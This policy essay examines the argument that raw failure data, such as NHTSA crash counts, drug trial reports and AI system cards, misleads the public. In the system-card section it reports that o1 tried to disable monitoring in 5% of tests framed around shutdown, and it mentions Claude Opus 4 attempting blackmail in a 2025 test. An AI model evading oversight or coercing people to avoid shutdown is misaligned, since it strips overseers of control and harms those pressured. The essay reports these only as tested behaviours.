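# The argument that publishing AI safety data misleads the public

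## What the argument says and what data it concerns

Companies that sell a new technology, and sometimes their regulators, argue that raw records of its failures should be withheld from the public, wholly or in part, because people will misread them and harm will follow. This is the misinterpretation argument. Car crash figures illustrate their concern. On June 15, 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published its first figures on crashes in vehicles using automated driving or driver assistance, and warned that it had not adjusted them for the number of vehicles or the miles driven. The same day, US Senators Markey and Blumenthal (2022) wrote to the agency that it had documented 392 crashes involving driver assistance, of which "a staggering 273" had occurred in Teslas.

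Nobody could tell from the count whether 273 crashes was a lot. Tesla had about 830,000 vehicles with such systems on US roads, according to TTNews' *NHTSA Says 273 Teslas With Automated Driving Systems Have Crashed*. That figure helps a little, but the miles those cars had driven with the system switched on were missing, as were the same figures for other carmakers.

NHTSA's figures were raw failure data, meaning counts or descriptions of individual failures published without a denominator, a comparator or a judgement of cause. The denominator is the amount of use in which the failures occurred, such as miles driven, doses given or test runs. The comparator is the failure rate of the alternative, measured in the same way. For a self-driving car, the alternative is usually a human driver; for a new drug, it may be an existing drug. Contextualized disclosure means publishing failure data with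 the denominator, comparator, conditions and uncertainty needed to interpret it. The main dispute is whether it can replace secrecy.

### The argument in five steps

1. Raw failure data lacks context.
2. Readers draw false conclusions from it, typically that the technology is more dangerous than it is.
3. They act on those conclusions: customers avoid the product, officials ban it, people sue.
4. Useful technology then arrives late, or companies test less and report less.
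5. So companies and regulators should withhold the data or limit its release.

The strongest version of the argument does not depend on a low opinion of the public. Even a careful reader cannot look up the mileage if only the manufacturer has it. Most readers do not have to be misled either, since a few legislators or judges can stop a product. The harm may also include deaths. If driverless cars crash less often than people do, each year of delay leads to deaths that the cars would have prevented. Unlike the victims of published crashes, the people who die this way cannot be identified, even by their families. The worry about testing is also serious, because a company that expects to be punished for every failure it finds has a reason to stop looking.

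Still, each step can fail. Step 2 requires readers to draw false conclusions. If a car really is dangerous and buyers avoid it after reading the crash data, the data hasn't misled them. Step 3 requires the misreading to cause the actions, and even the senators' letter is an awkward example of this. Markey and Blumenthal had questioned carmakers about these systems since 2018, and they took the new figures as proof that they "were right to be alarmed". They asked for more investigation and enforcement, and they praised NHTSA for publishing.

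Even if the first four steps are all true, the fifth, that the data should be withheld, does not follow. The harm described in those steps comes from missing context, so it could be prevented by either withholding the data or supplying the context. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that supplying the context would fail or be too burdensome.

Adding context to a published number might well fail to prevent misreading, because the context may not exist, readers may skip it, or the number may circulate without it. The June 2022 release tests this only partly. NHTSA warned plainly that its data could not support comparisons between manufacturers, and the senators singled out one manufacturer anyway. But the release included only a warning that the mileage was missing, not the mileage itself, so nobody learned how the senators would have read a rate.

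In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing its crash reporting rules, NHTSA describes the rules as an early-warning mechanism for finding defects, which it did not design for "apples-to-apples" comparison. The agency says that adding total fleet mileage would change the focus of the rules and the burden on companies. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces rules that do require data on vehicle miles traveled, so the burden is evidently manageable in some cases. But California's rules apply to a few dozen companies with permits for self-driving vehicles, while the federal rules also cover driver assistance in privately owned cars. Some of those cars send little data back to the manufacturer, which may not know how far they were driven with the system on.

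Even where context would not prevent misreading, withholding data also takes it away from readers who would have understood it. "Limit its release" also covers some fairly mild measures. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) accept that it may sometimes be appropriate to disclose data only to a government agency or a credible outside auditor. Evidence that newspapers misread a crash count would be no reason to keep the count from the auditor.

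### The records in dispute

The 2022 crash figures came from NHTSA's Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. An automated driving system is meant to do all of the driving within set conditions. The driver assistance covered by the order steers and controls speed while the human stays fully attentive. The order names 106 manufacturers and operators, who write the reports and send them to NHTSA. They must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the consequences were serious enough. The threshold for seriousness is lower for automated driving. Reports of the worst crashes are due within five days, and a company must file even if it has not verified the information it received.

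NHTSA publishes data files, updated monthly, that list the company's name, the model, the month, the road conditions and a narrative of each crash, leaving out anything private or confidential. On the web page that carries the files, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data automatically may report more crashes than one that has to wait for customers to complain, so better monitoring can make a company look worse.

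Self-driving companies have also reported disengagements, in which a test driver takes over from a self-driving system or the system hands back control, whether or not a crash follows. Companies testing in California reported these events each year to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which published the reports. The reports included miles driven, more than 9 million in the year to November 2025, but California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) cautions that they are not for comparing companies. One company may test on quiet suburban roads and another downtown, so accounting for mileage is not enough to make their figures comparable. The rules that the state adopted in April 2026 drop disengagement reports. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026),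 companies will instead report system failures, hard braking during tests, vehicles stuck in a traffic lane and total miles traveled.

Three kinds of record about medicines matter here. The first is the clinical trial report, which describes how a trial ran and what happened to the patients. Drug companies submit these reports to a regulator when they apply for approval, and in Europe the regulator then publishes many of them. *Clinical Data Publication (Policy 0070) relaunch* (Quigley, 2024) set out the European Medicines Agency's plan to include drugs it had turned down and applications that companies had withdrawn. Kirkegaard (2025), a regulatory specialist in the industry, writes that this wider policy has applied since April 2025. A controlled trial counts health problems both in patients who took the drug and in patients who did not, so its results come with a denominator and a comparison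 group and are hardly raw data.

Spontaneous reports, which are some of the rawest safety data, are unverified reports that a health problem followed a medicine or vaccine. They do not show that the product caused the problem. Patients and health professionals send them to the manufacturer or to a regulator. The European policy on trial data does not cover them, and the European Medicines Agency's *Clinical data publication* refers readers to a separate policy on access. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has handled about 6 million reports of adverse events a year. An adverse event is any unwelcome medical occurrence after use of a product, whatever its cause. In March 2026 the FDA opened a single public dashboard and began moving from quarterly to real-time publication. It tells users of the dashboard that they cannot work out from the reports how often an event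 occurs. One reason is that a lawsuit or a news story about a side effect leads more people to report it. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), which contains the internationally agreed definitions, calls this stimulated reporting.

A complete response letter is written by the FDA to tell a company why it has not approved the company's drug. The FDA historically did not publish letters about pending applications, so the company was normally the only reader, and the public learned only what the company chose to announce. In July 2025 the FDA released a first batch of letters, for drugs it had since approved, and that September it promised to release future letters promptly after sending them. It blacks out trade secrets and confidential commercial information in the public copies. According to the FDA's *Complete Response Letters*, the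 letters contain the agency's analysis of the data and the specific deficiencies it found. Anyone who wants the letters withheld for fear of misreading therefore has to argue that the public will misunderstand a reasoned judgement, which is much harder than arguing that it will misunderstand a tally.

The main record in AI is the system card, a report that a developer publishes with a model, covering its abilities, safety tests and failures. The model card is an older and often shorter form. The developer largely determines what the public sees by choosing what to test and include. Bommasani and colleagues quote a result from the system card for o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. In tests set up to suggest that the model was being monitored and would be shut down if it acted on its goal, it tried to disable the monitoring in 5% of cases. This is an elicited failure rate, the share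 of runs in which a model fails in a test designed to provoke the failure, rather than the rate in ordinary use.

The denominator is given here, but it is easy to mistake for another one. A reader who concludes that o1 sabotaged its overseers in one out of twenty ordinary conversations makes the kind of error step 2 describes. Bommasani and colleagues warn that the public may also make the opposite error and take pre-release tests as assurances of safety. That misreading doesn't hurt any company's sales, and companies usually leave it out when they make the misinterpretation argument.

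AI incident reports describe harms and near misses that occur after a model is deployed. A developer may file one with a government office, which may keep it confidential, or a user or journalist may submit one to a public database. Bommasani and colleagues recommend adverse event reporting for AI, arguing that even perfect safety policies will not prevent every serious harm. They also cite a 2024 transparency index of major developers, in which the average score for disclosing a model's effects after deployment was 15%. Developers hold most of the information on how much people use their models, just as carmakers hold most of the mileage data, and a list of incidents without that information is again raw failure data.

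### Other grounds for secrecy

Four other reasons for withholding failure data are often given alongside the misinterpretation argument: trade secrets, personal privacy, security and the cost of compliance. These reasons would be just as strong if every reader understood the data perfectly, whereas the misinterpretation argument would no longer apply.

Publishing a trade secret does harm when a competitor understands it. The usual remedy is to black out the sensitive passage and publish the rest, as the FDA does with its letters. Withholding personal details protects patients and drivers, whose identities are seldom needed to understand a failure. NHTSA, for example, gives the month of a crash but not the day, and withholds the last six digits of the vehicle's identification number. The security concern is that readers who understood a full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards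 could use it to do the same. Bommasani and colleagues name security and competition among the arguments against transparency.

The burden of compliance is separate from any effect on readers, because a company must compile the record even if it then stays in a regulator's files. NHTSA estimates that its crash reporting takes some 110 companies a total of 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319 under the earlier rules, at about two hours per report. That averages roughly 175 hours per company, though companies with large fleets will spend far more.

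These grounds can conflict with the misinterpretation argument. The risk of misreading is a reason to publish more data, namely the mileage or the number of users, while trade secrecy and compliance cost are reasons to publish less. A company may refuse to release its mileage because competitors could use it, and then object to a published crash count because the count lacks mileage. The company has then withheld the very context it says is missing, so it has to defend its claim about trade secrets rather than its claim about misreading.

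## How carmakers, drug regulators and AI companies have used the argument

Self-driving companies objected to the public use of their test records before the federal Standing General Order existed. In 2020 they said California's disengagement counts were neither a relevant nor an accurate measure of technical progress, according to FenderBender's *Self-Driving Car Startups Question Data Mandate* (2020). They, and later the carmakers, went on to object to the federal order, which was broader.

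### Crash reports

At first the objection was about who would see the data. Soon after NHTSA issued the order in June 2021, Ariel Wolf, a lawyer for self-driving car and truck companies, said his clients were comfortable talking to the regulator and accepted the need to share data with it. But he said the government would now treat crash reports as "publicly disclosable" and had not consulted the industry. Wolf wanted crash data to be "put in the hands of the right people", as quoted in FreightWaves' *Questioning new federal crash data requirements*. This implies that some people should not have the data, but not that they would misunderstand it. The companies also worried that competitors would see proprietary information.

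Wolf was more explicit in January 2022, as general counsel of the Self-Driving Coalition for Safer Streets, a lobby group whose members included Waymo, Cruise, Ford and Uber. Wolf said the industry's efforts to make driving safer risked being "drowned out by misinformation, inflation or dubious data without context". According to The Star's *Autonomous car developers lobby to defang US safety data regulations*, the industry wanted NHTSA to limit how much companies had to report about each crash. But shorter reports usually contain less context, so the limit could worsen the problem Wolf described. Safety groups replied that tracking the technology's progress required more information.

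The coalition made one request that would have helped readers. In 2021 it asked NHTSA to distinguish its members' vehicles, which drive themselves, from "driver assistance technology like Tesla's". Readers can learn little about either technology from a combined crash count.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group that represents most major carmakers except Tesla, set out the argument at greater length in a memo, *Dig Deeper* (2022). It sent the memo to "interested parties" on June 7, eight days before NHTSA released its first figures. The Alliance pointed out that five crashes in a million miles are very different from five crashes in 100 miles, which is a rate 10,000 times higher. It also warned against comparing self-driving test cars with ordinary traffic. Nearly every reported crash of an automated driving system had involved a test vehicle, and developers look for worst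 cases during testing so that they can design for them. Figures without enough detail and context, it wrote, would create "misperceptions about what is 'safe'" and could "erode consumer confidence".

These are the first three steps of the misinterpretation argument, but the Alliance did not go on to the fifth. It said that it supported transparency, and it asked for contextualized disclosure, with more data on how many vehicles had the technology, how many miles they had driven, and how NHTSA had adjusted for differences in reporting between companies.

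NHTSA had not collected the mileage, and the Alliance did not offer to supply it, although its own members were the most likely to have it. The Alliance also suggested comparing the figures with the number of vehicles without the technology that had crashed in the same period. That comparison would not account for mileage either. Vehicles without the technology cover far more miles in total, so they would have far more crashes even if they were safer per mile. The Alliance also assumed that the technology made driving safer, asking for context that would "accurately reflect these important safety benefits", when crash rates per mile could equally well have shown no benefit.

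Tesla had the strongest grievance about the figures because it had reported the most crashes, over 1,600 by January 2025. That was more than four in five of all the driver-assistance crashes reported under the order. In NPR's *Safety advocates fear Tesla will face less accountability for car crashes* (2025), Rohan Patel, a former vice president of policy at Tesla, said that the public was "being confused by erroneous data that lacks context and lacks analysis" and that the rate of such incidents was "quite low".

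Patel was right that the comparison with other carmakers is unfair. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, said in Reuters' *Trump team wants to scrap car-crash reporting rule that Tesla opposes* that Tesla, unlike other companies, collects crash data in real time and probably reports a "far greater proportion" of its incidents. Tesla also has more cars with these systems, and their drivers use them more often. But none of this shows that Tesla's crash rate is low. Elon Musk, its chief executive, has often said that its cars are safer per mile than human drivers, but critics told NPR that he had never released the evidence. Patel was therefore asking the public to disregard the published crash count in favor of a rate it could not check.

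Tesla's preferred remedy is known only second-hand. Two people familiar with its executives' thinking told Reuters in December 2024 that the company believed NHTSA presented the data in ways that misled consumers. One of them said the executives had discussed with Musk the need to push for scrapping the reporting requirement. Donald Trump's transition team recommended scrapping it because it considered the data collection "excessive". Reuters could not establish whether Musk had any part in the recommendation.

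The misinterpretation argument does not justify scrapping the reporting requirement. If consumers misread a table, NHTSA could change the table or stop publishing it. Ending the requirement would also deprive NHTSA's investigators of the reports, though no one had claimed that the investigators were misreading them. By the agency's count at the time, the data had influenced ten investigations into six companies and nine recalls involving four companies.

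In May 2026, when NHTSA proposed to renew the order, the Alliance repeated its complaint from four years earlier that the data "lacks context or normalization" for the number of vehicles or miles traveled (Alliance for Automotive Innovation, 2026). It added that the data was inadequate for valid statistical comparison or sound policy. The group objected to continuing the order "in its current form" and asked NHTSA to stop collecting reports on driver assistance entirely. It no longer asked for the mileage. For automated driving, it wanted to exclude minor property damage. It also proposed counting a crash only if the system had been on in the five seconds beforehand, instead of the current 30.

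Most of the comment was about the cost of compliance, rather than the claim that the data misleads the public. The Alliance had a point about scale. Driver assistance of this kind was available in roughly half of new vehicles by the 2025 model year, so an order written when the technology was new would soon cover most new cars. The Alliance also argued that NHTSA would still receive consumer complaints and the reports that carmakers file under older rules. But by NHTSA's estimates, the change would reduce the number of crashes that companies must report each year by about two-fifths, without adding context to the remaining reports.

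The Alliance said it would support a national data repository, run by NHTSA, if the repository collected "useful, meaningful and objective data" and if the law barred states and cities from imposing their own reporting requirements. The repository could include mileage, though the Alliance did not say that it should. The bar on state requirements would presumably also stop California from collecting the mileage that its 2026 rules require. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) had noticed the same gap in the data, but in the same consultation it asked NHTSA to fill the gap by requiring standardized reporting of vehicle miles traveled.

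NHTSA rejected both requests. It kept the driver-assistance reports because they had informed numerous investigations, and it kept the 30-second window because drivers take time to resume control and may be unsure whether the system is on. The agency can ask a company for mileage when it follows up a crash, so the lack of mileage in the published data is a much smaller problem for NHTSA than for public readers. NHTSA promised to consider ways of presenting the data that would help the public review it.

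### Drug trials

In the dispute over medicines, the concern was about scientists reading the data. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) called on drug companies and regulators to open their full trial reports to independent researchers. These reports contain a trial's protocol, analysis plan and detailed results, and may run to thousands of pages, while a journal article has a few. The three were reviewing the evidence on the influenza drug Tamiflu for Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical research. Roche, the manufacturer, had publicly promised in December 2009 to release full reports on ten trials "within the coming days". It sent about 3,200 pages, which the reviewers found were only a fraction of the whole.

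Over the next year and a half Roche gave several reasons for not sending the rest, including patient confidentiality and intellectual property. In August 2010 it said that some of the reviewers were unlikely to be independent and had published articles on Tamiflu that lacked "scientific rigor and objectivity", a reason that resembles the misinterpretation argument. The following April it added that weighing a drug's benefits and risks was the job of regulators, and that they had done it. Doshi and colleagues replied that Roche had never answered their request for specifics about the alleged bias. The European Medicines Agency, one of the regulators, had not received full reports for at least 15 of the Tamiflu trials, apparently because it had not asked for them.

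Doshi and colleagues did take one version of the worry seriously, that an opponent of a drug could search a huge dataset and pick out whatever looked bad. They proposed requiring researchers to register their protocols publicly in advance, so that other people could see if a researcher had tried different questions or methods until something alarming turned up.

Five European regulators responded in the same issue of the journal with *Open Clinical Trial Data for All?* (Eichler, Abadie and colleagues, 2012). They wrote in a personal capacity, but they included the European Medicines Agency's senior medical officer, Hans-Georg Eichler, and its executive director, Guido Rasi. They conceded that trial data should not count as commercially confidential, that independent reanalysis could benefit public health, and that keeping access as limited as it was would be "neither desirable nor realistic".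 They were discussing complete datasets, including individual patients' records, for drugs that regulators had already assessed.

Eichler and colleagues were concerned about the analysts. Academics have no drug to sell, but they have careers to advance and positions to defend, and "more often than not, ego trumps money". An academic can also get a striking result by running many tests. Researchers conventionally call an effect statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Someone who runs 20 independent tests on a drug that has no effect has about a 64% chance of at least one significant result, and may publish that one without mentioning the other 19. Eichler and colleagues feared that misleading papers would lead to "urgent calls for regulatory action" and, at worst, to "unfounded health scares" in which patients refused vaccines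 or stopped taking their medicines.

The regulators' argument is more careful than the one about crash counts. Trial data has a denominator and a comparison group, and its readers are competent, so the danger the regulators describe comes from those readers' incentives. They cited independent meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials, that were flawed or that later evidence contradicted. These examples show that independent analysts can be wrong, but they date from a time when full trial data was mostly closed to outsiders. They therefore do not show whether open data would lead to more such errors or help other researchers catch them sooner.

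Instead of secrecy, the regulators wanted agreed standards for protecting personal data, quality standards for reanalyses that might prompt regulatory action, and rules for sharing that might require researchers to submit a full analysis plan before receiving the data. Doshi and colleagues had suggested something close to this. They had called Roche's request for such a plan "reasonable" and had sent the company their published protocol. The remaining disagreement was mostly over whether a plan should be a condition of access and who would judge it.

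Eichler made a similar argument at a meeting in the European Parliament in June 2012, expressing great concern that people might misuse or misinterpret the "treasure trove" of raw trial data if it were released. Els Torreele of the Open Society Foundations, a philanthropic network that funded one of the meeting's organizers, was surprised to hear inappropriate use described as a future risk, "since today we have exactly that". Torreele said the companies owned the data and had "vested interests in a positive outcome". The exchange appears in Open Society Foundations' *How Secrecy in Medical Research Harms our Health*.

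Torreele's reply shows that restricting access leaves the analysis to companies, which also have a motive to misread the data, but not that outside analysts would be careful. Eichler and colleagues could answer that they wanted equal scrutiny for company and academic analyses because regulators routinely inspect only the companies' work. That is a fair point, but it supports checking outsiders' work, and other scientists can check a reanalysis properly only if they can get the data too.

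The drug industry repeated the regulators' worry a year later. In 2013 the European Medicines Agency consulted on a draft policy to publish most trial documents on its website and release patient-level data on request, subject to conditions. The consultation drew more than 1,000 comments, according to CPhI Online's *European Medicines Agency Updates on Development of its Policy*. The European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations (EFPIA) warned that the policy would undermine trust in the approval of medicines and introduce "risks of misinterpretation and misuse". EFPIA's *Submission of comments on 'Policy 0070'* (2013) quoted Eichler and colleagues' passage about health scares as proof that the regulators shared its concerns.

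In its submission, EFPIA quoted regulators but left out their view that trial data should not be commercially confidential. EFPIA also "strongly contests" the agency's statement of nearly the same view, and argues that some trial data is a trade secret. The regulators it quoted therefore agreed with only one of its two grounds.

EFPIA wanted researchers to submit an analysis plan to a scientific review board before receiving patient-level data, and to work on the data without downloading it. It asked why the draft did not require an applicant to include a qualified statistician. The industry committed to releasing at least the synopses of trial reports for newly approved medicines to the general public. EFPIA wrote that the agency should not adopt a more open approach unless that approach could guarantee that every secondary analysis would meet the highest scientific standard. No system of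 access could guarantee this, and neither could any company for its own analyses.

Reviewing analysis plans in advance is a sensible safeguard against fishing for results. But EFPIA argued that the company that ran a trial should control access to the patient-level data. Torreele's objection applies directly to that position, because the company would help decide which researchers could look for faults in its own product.

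Its director general, Bergström (2013), in *Continuing towards a responsible data transparency*, summed up the position as supporting "responsible" rather than "full" transparency. The head of PhRMA, the equivalent trade group in the United States, went further and said that the European plan would "risk damaging public health and patient welfare", according to Scrip's *PhRMA chief defends 'alternative' data-sharing plan*. PhRMA also opposed an American proposal to release patient-level data with the names of the drugs removed. It told the FDA that this would endanger privacy, help competitors and lead to "unjustified second-guessing" of the agency's decisions, according to BioCentury's *PhRMA opposes EMA, FDA transparency policies*. But one of the main reasons to publish trial data is that second-guessing can uncover real mistakes, and nobody can tell beforehand whether it will be justified.

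The industry also looked for other people to voice the argument. Outsourcing-Pharma's *EFPIA and PhRMA Accused of Mobilising Patients Against EU Trial Transparency Plans* (2013) reported that an EFPIA email, leaked in July 2013, called on companies to enlist patient groups, who would warn that "non-scientific re-use of data" could endanger public health. Bergström told the trade publication eyeforpharma that the email merely described how the industry would carry out its own commitment to share data with researchers, for which it hoped to win patients' support. The email does not prove that EFPIA's concern was insincere, since lobbyists recruit allies for good arguments too. But the industry proposed to protect patients from misleading research, and one federation of patient groups said in the European Patients' Forum's *EPF Statement* (2013) that it had always wanted the results of all trials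 published. The federation also denied that the industry had mobilized it.

Not every company agreed with EFPIA. Norgine told the European Medicines Agency that it was "fully supportive" of publishing all the clinical data behind regulatory decisions, according to the agency's *Overview of comments received on 'Publication and access to clinical-trial data'* (2014).

### AI test results

The closest AI equivalent of a crash count is an elicited failure rate in a system card. A developer would be using the misinterpretation argument only if it went beyond warning that people may misread this rate and concluded that it should withhold the rate, or show it only to a regulator or auditor.

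Criticizing news coverage of safety data is different from arguing that the data should not be published. A researcher might object to a headline about Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, attempting blackmail in a 2025 test. That researcher is criticizing a journalist's account of a published result, and may want Anthropic to publish more. A journalist can also predict public alarm without proposing to withhold anything, and trade groups can oppose a reporting law on grounds of cost, security or competition. These distinctions do not establish whether a particular developer has used the misinterpretation argument against a bill.

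AI developers also have less need to make the argument publicly. A carmaker must report any crash that meets NHTSA's criteria, so to avoid the publicity it has to persuade the agency to change the rules. An AI developer can leave a test result out of its system card without explaining why. Developers' silence would therefore be weak evidence that they do not worry about the public misreading their results. Omitted results are equally weak evidence of such worry, since a developer may have considered them dangerous, unreliable or uninteresting.

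### Different readers, different remedies

The carmakers mainly worried that the general public would see a count and be unable to find the mileage. Drug regulators and companies mainly worried about expert analysts, who would have the whole dataset and might keep analysing it until they got the result they wanted. Publishing the mileage alongside the count would largely address the carmakers' concern, but a similar step would not stop a scientist from running 20 tests and reporting one. A public analysis plan is a better remedy for that problem.

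| Speaker | Data at issue | Feared reader | Feared harm | Remedy sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf in 2022, quoted by The Star | Federal crash reports | General public | Misinformation drowns out efforts to make driving safer | Less data reported per crash |
| Alliance for Automotive Innovation, 2022 | First federal crash figures | Consumers | Loss of confidence in the technology | Publication with fleet size, mileage and a comparison with ordinary cars |
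| Tesla executives, according to unnamed sources of Reuters | Crash counts by manufacturer | Consumers | An unfairly bad view of Tesla's safety | An end to the reporting requirement |
| Alliance for Automotive Innovation, 2026 | Federal crash reports | Policymakers, by implication | Unsound policy | No reports on driver assistance; one national repository and no state reporting |
| Eichler and colleagues | Full trial datasets, including patient records | Independent analysts | Health scares; patients refuse vaccines or stop treatment | Privacy and quality standards; possibly an analysis plan before access |
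| EFPIA | Trial reports and patient-level data | Independent analysts | False hopes or fears among patients; less trust in regulators | Expert review of research plans; company control of patient-level data |
| PhRMA, quoted by BioCentury | Patient-level data held by the FDA | Independent analysts, by implication | "Unjustified second-guessing" of FDA decisions | No release as the FDA proposed |

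## How a raw failure count can mislead

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation is right that federal crash data lacks context, whatever one thinks of its proposals. A failure count can mislead even a careful reader, and knowing the mileage corrects only some of the errors.

### The missing denominator

Crash counts don't show which of two fleets is safer unless the companies also publish their mileage. Suppose fleet A had 60 crashes in a year and fleet B had 12. If fleet A drove more than five times as far as fleet B, it had the lower crash rate.

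| | Crashes | Miles driven | Crashes per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet A | 60 | 20 million | 3 | 2.3 to 3.9 |
| Fleet B | 12 | 1 million | 12 | 6.2 to 21.0 |

The ranking reverses. Mile for mile, fleet B crashes four times as often.

The last column gives an exact 95% interval because a fleet's crash count varies by chance from year to year, even when its level of safety stays the same. If crashes happen independently and at a steady average rate, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, so a fleet averaging μ crashes has exactly k with probability e^(−μ)μ^k/k!. Fleet B had 12 crashes, and its interval runs from 6.2, the average at which 12 or more crashes would occur only 2.5% of the time, to 21.0, the average at which 12 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. For fleet A, the limits are 45.8 and 77.2 crashes, which are divided by 20 to give the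 figures in the table.

The two intervals do not overlap, so luck is a poor explanation for the difference. With less driving, luck might have explained it. A fleet with one crash in 100,000 miles has a rate of 10 per million, but its interval runs from about 0.3 to 56, so a reader can learn almost nothing from it.

Readers of the federal crash data cannot do this calculation for most companies, because manufacturers hold the mileage and, as NHTSA noted in 2022, do not report it to the agency. In May 2026 the agency declined to collect it, because its crash-reporting order is meant for early warning and reporting mileage would burden companies further.

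The first reason is partly right. An investigator who reads that a driverless car passed a stopped school bus doesn't need a crash rate to start asking questions. But a denominator also helps with early warning, because ten similar crashes in a month are more worrying if the fleet's mileage stayed flat than if it had just tripled.

The burden of reporting mileage depends on the technology. NHTSA expects 67 companies a year to report crashes involving automated driving. If each also submitted one mileage figure a month, and each figure took two hours to prepare, the time the agency allows for a crash report, the total would be 1,608 hours a year, adding about 8% to the present burden of 19,208 hours. Breaking the figure down by city, and by whether a human driver was on board, would take longer. The objection is much stronger for driver assistance in privately owned cars, because some manufacturers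 do not receive the data. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which may reopen the question of mileage reporting.

Outsiders can calculate a company's crash rate only if the company chooses to publish its mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless miles and, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*, supports fuller reporting requirements. Other companies publish little or nothing. A company with a low crash rate has more reason to release its mileage than one with a high rate, so the rates that outsiders can calculate may well be lower than average.

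### Comparing like with like

Fleet A's rate of 3 crashes per million miles is better than the human rate if human drivers on the same streets have 5, and worse if they have 2. The human rate varies considerably by location. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found 2.40 police-reported crashes per million miles in the San Francisco area and 4.63 in Phoenix, excluding freeways. Some of that gap may come from different reporting rules, since Arizona's threshold for reporting property damage was $300 and California's was $1,000.

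A fair comparison also has to count the same kind of event on both sides. People mainly tell the police about fairly serious crashes. More than half of US crashes, and about a third of those with injuries, go unreported. Until 2025, self-driving companies had to tell NHTSA about almost any physical contact. One company reported a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

Teoh and colleagues therefore had to cut the federal records down before they could compare them with anything.

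| Records from July 2021 to December 2024 | Number left |
|---|---|
| All reports on highly automated vehicles | 1,692 |
| After removing duplicates and updates | 977 |
| After removing events that were off public roads, happened with the automation off or were not really crashes, and two with unusable narratives | 736 |
| Serious enough that a reasonable person would, or might, have told the police | 159 |
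| Involving Waymo vehicles | 89 |
| Involving Waymo vehicles with no human driver | 64 |

In the third row, they discarded about 25% of the crashes. The 64 that remained at the end occurred over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate of 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%).

The study's tables also show the result without the severity filter. Of the 736 crashes, 372 involved driverless Waymo vehicles. Dividing all 372 by the same mileage gives 7.4 crashes per million miles, which is 83% higher than the human rate. A reader with both a denominator and a comparator could still get the answer backwards by counting every scrape for Waymo but only police-reported crashes for human drivers.

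So the result depends heavily on the filter, which is a matter of judgement. Teoh and colleagues read the crash narratives and settled each case by the agreement of at least two of the three researchers, or by discussion. They included 39 "maybe" cases in Waymo's 64, which counted against the company; without them, its rate would have been 88% below the human rate. Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if about 203 of the 372 crashes had been serious enough for the police, more than three times as many as the researchers found, so they could have misjudged many cases without changing the direction of the result.

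The mix of cities doesn't explain the difference either. Most of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix, where humans crash more. At each city's human crash rate, the miles Waymo drove would have produced about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is still 67% fewer.

The result covers only one company, Waymo, on ordinary streets in four urban areas, and it relies on Waymo's own mileage figure. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, which gives an exact confidence interval of about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. A car that is better than the average driver is also not necessarily safe, because that average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

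### Severity and fault

A total counts a dented bumper the same as a broken leg. Of the 736 crashes, 641 involved no injury, six involved a serious one and none was fatal. The mix of minor and serious crashes also differs between companies. Waymo had 488 crashes, about three and a half times as many as the 141 at Cruise, the self-driving company owned by General Motors. But the researchers judged 35% of Cruise's crashes at least possibly serious enough for the police, against 18% of Waymo's. Counting only those crashes, Waymo had 89 and Cruise had 50, a much smaller gap. Without Cruise's mileage, nobody can tell from either comparison which company's cars were safer.

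Counting only injuries helps, but it can make driverless cars seem to drive better than they do, because an empty car has no occupants to hurt. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% below the human rate, but the Waymo car was empty in 31 of its 64 crashes. Teoh and colleagues reasonably call having nobody aboard to hurt a benefit of driverless cars, but it is not evidence of better driving, and the benefit shrinks if empty cars add to traffic.

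A crash count also doesn't show who was at fault, so a headline about 736 crashes "by" self-driving cars would be wrong about most of them. At the time, NHTSA's order required a report whenever a company's automated vehicle hit something, something hit it, or someone alleged that it had contributed to another vehicle's crash. In 429 of the 736 crashes, the automated vehicle was stationary. The researchers thought it was, or may have been, the main contributor in 77, about one in ten.

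Excluding every crash that someone else caused would also be a mistake. A car that brakes hard for no reason will get hit from behind, and the blame will usually fall on the driver behind. If Waymo's cars did this often, other drivers would rear-end them unusually often. In two-vehicle crashes, drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 0.26 times per million miles, compared with 0.43 for human-driven cars. That is 40% lower, but with only 13 such crashes, the interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher. This is weak evidence against a braking problem, and a count of only the crashes where the automated car was at fault would have left it out. Any judgement of fault also relies on narratives that the companies write, nearly all of which had some passages blacked out.

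### Uneven reporting and changed rules

Dividing by mileage doesn't correct for crashes that a company never hears about. The reported rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of crashes the company records. If two carmakers each have 10 crashes per million miles, but one learns of 90% of them and the other learns of 30%, their published rates will be 9 and 3, so the one with better monitoring will look three times as dangerous.

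Manufacturers can miss serious crashes too. According to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later. It learned of another, in Philadelphia, a month afterwards, when federal investigators contacted the company.

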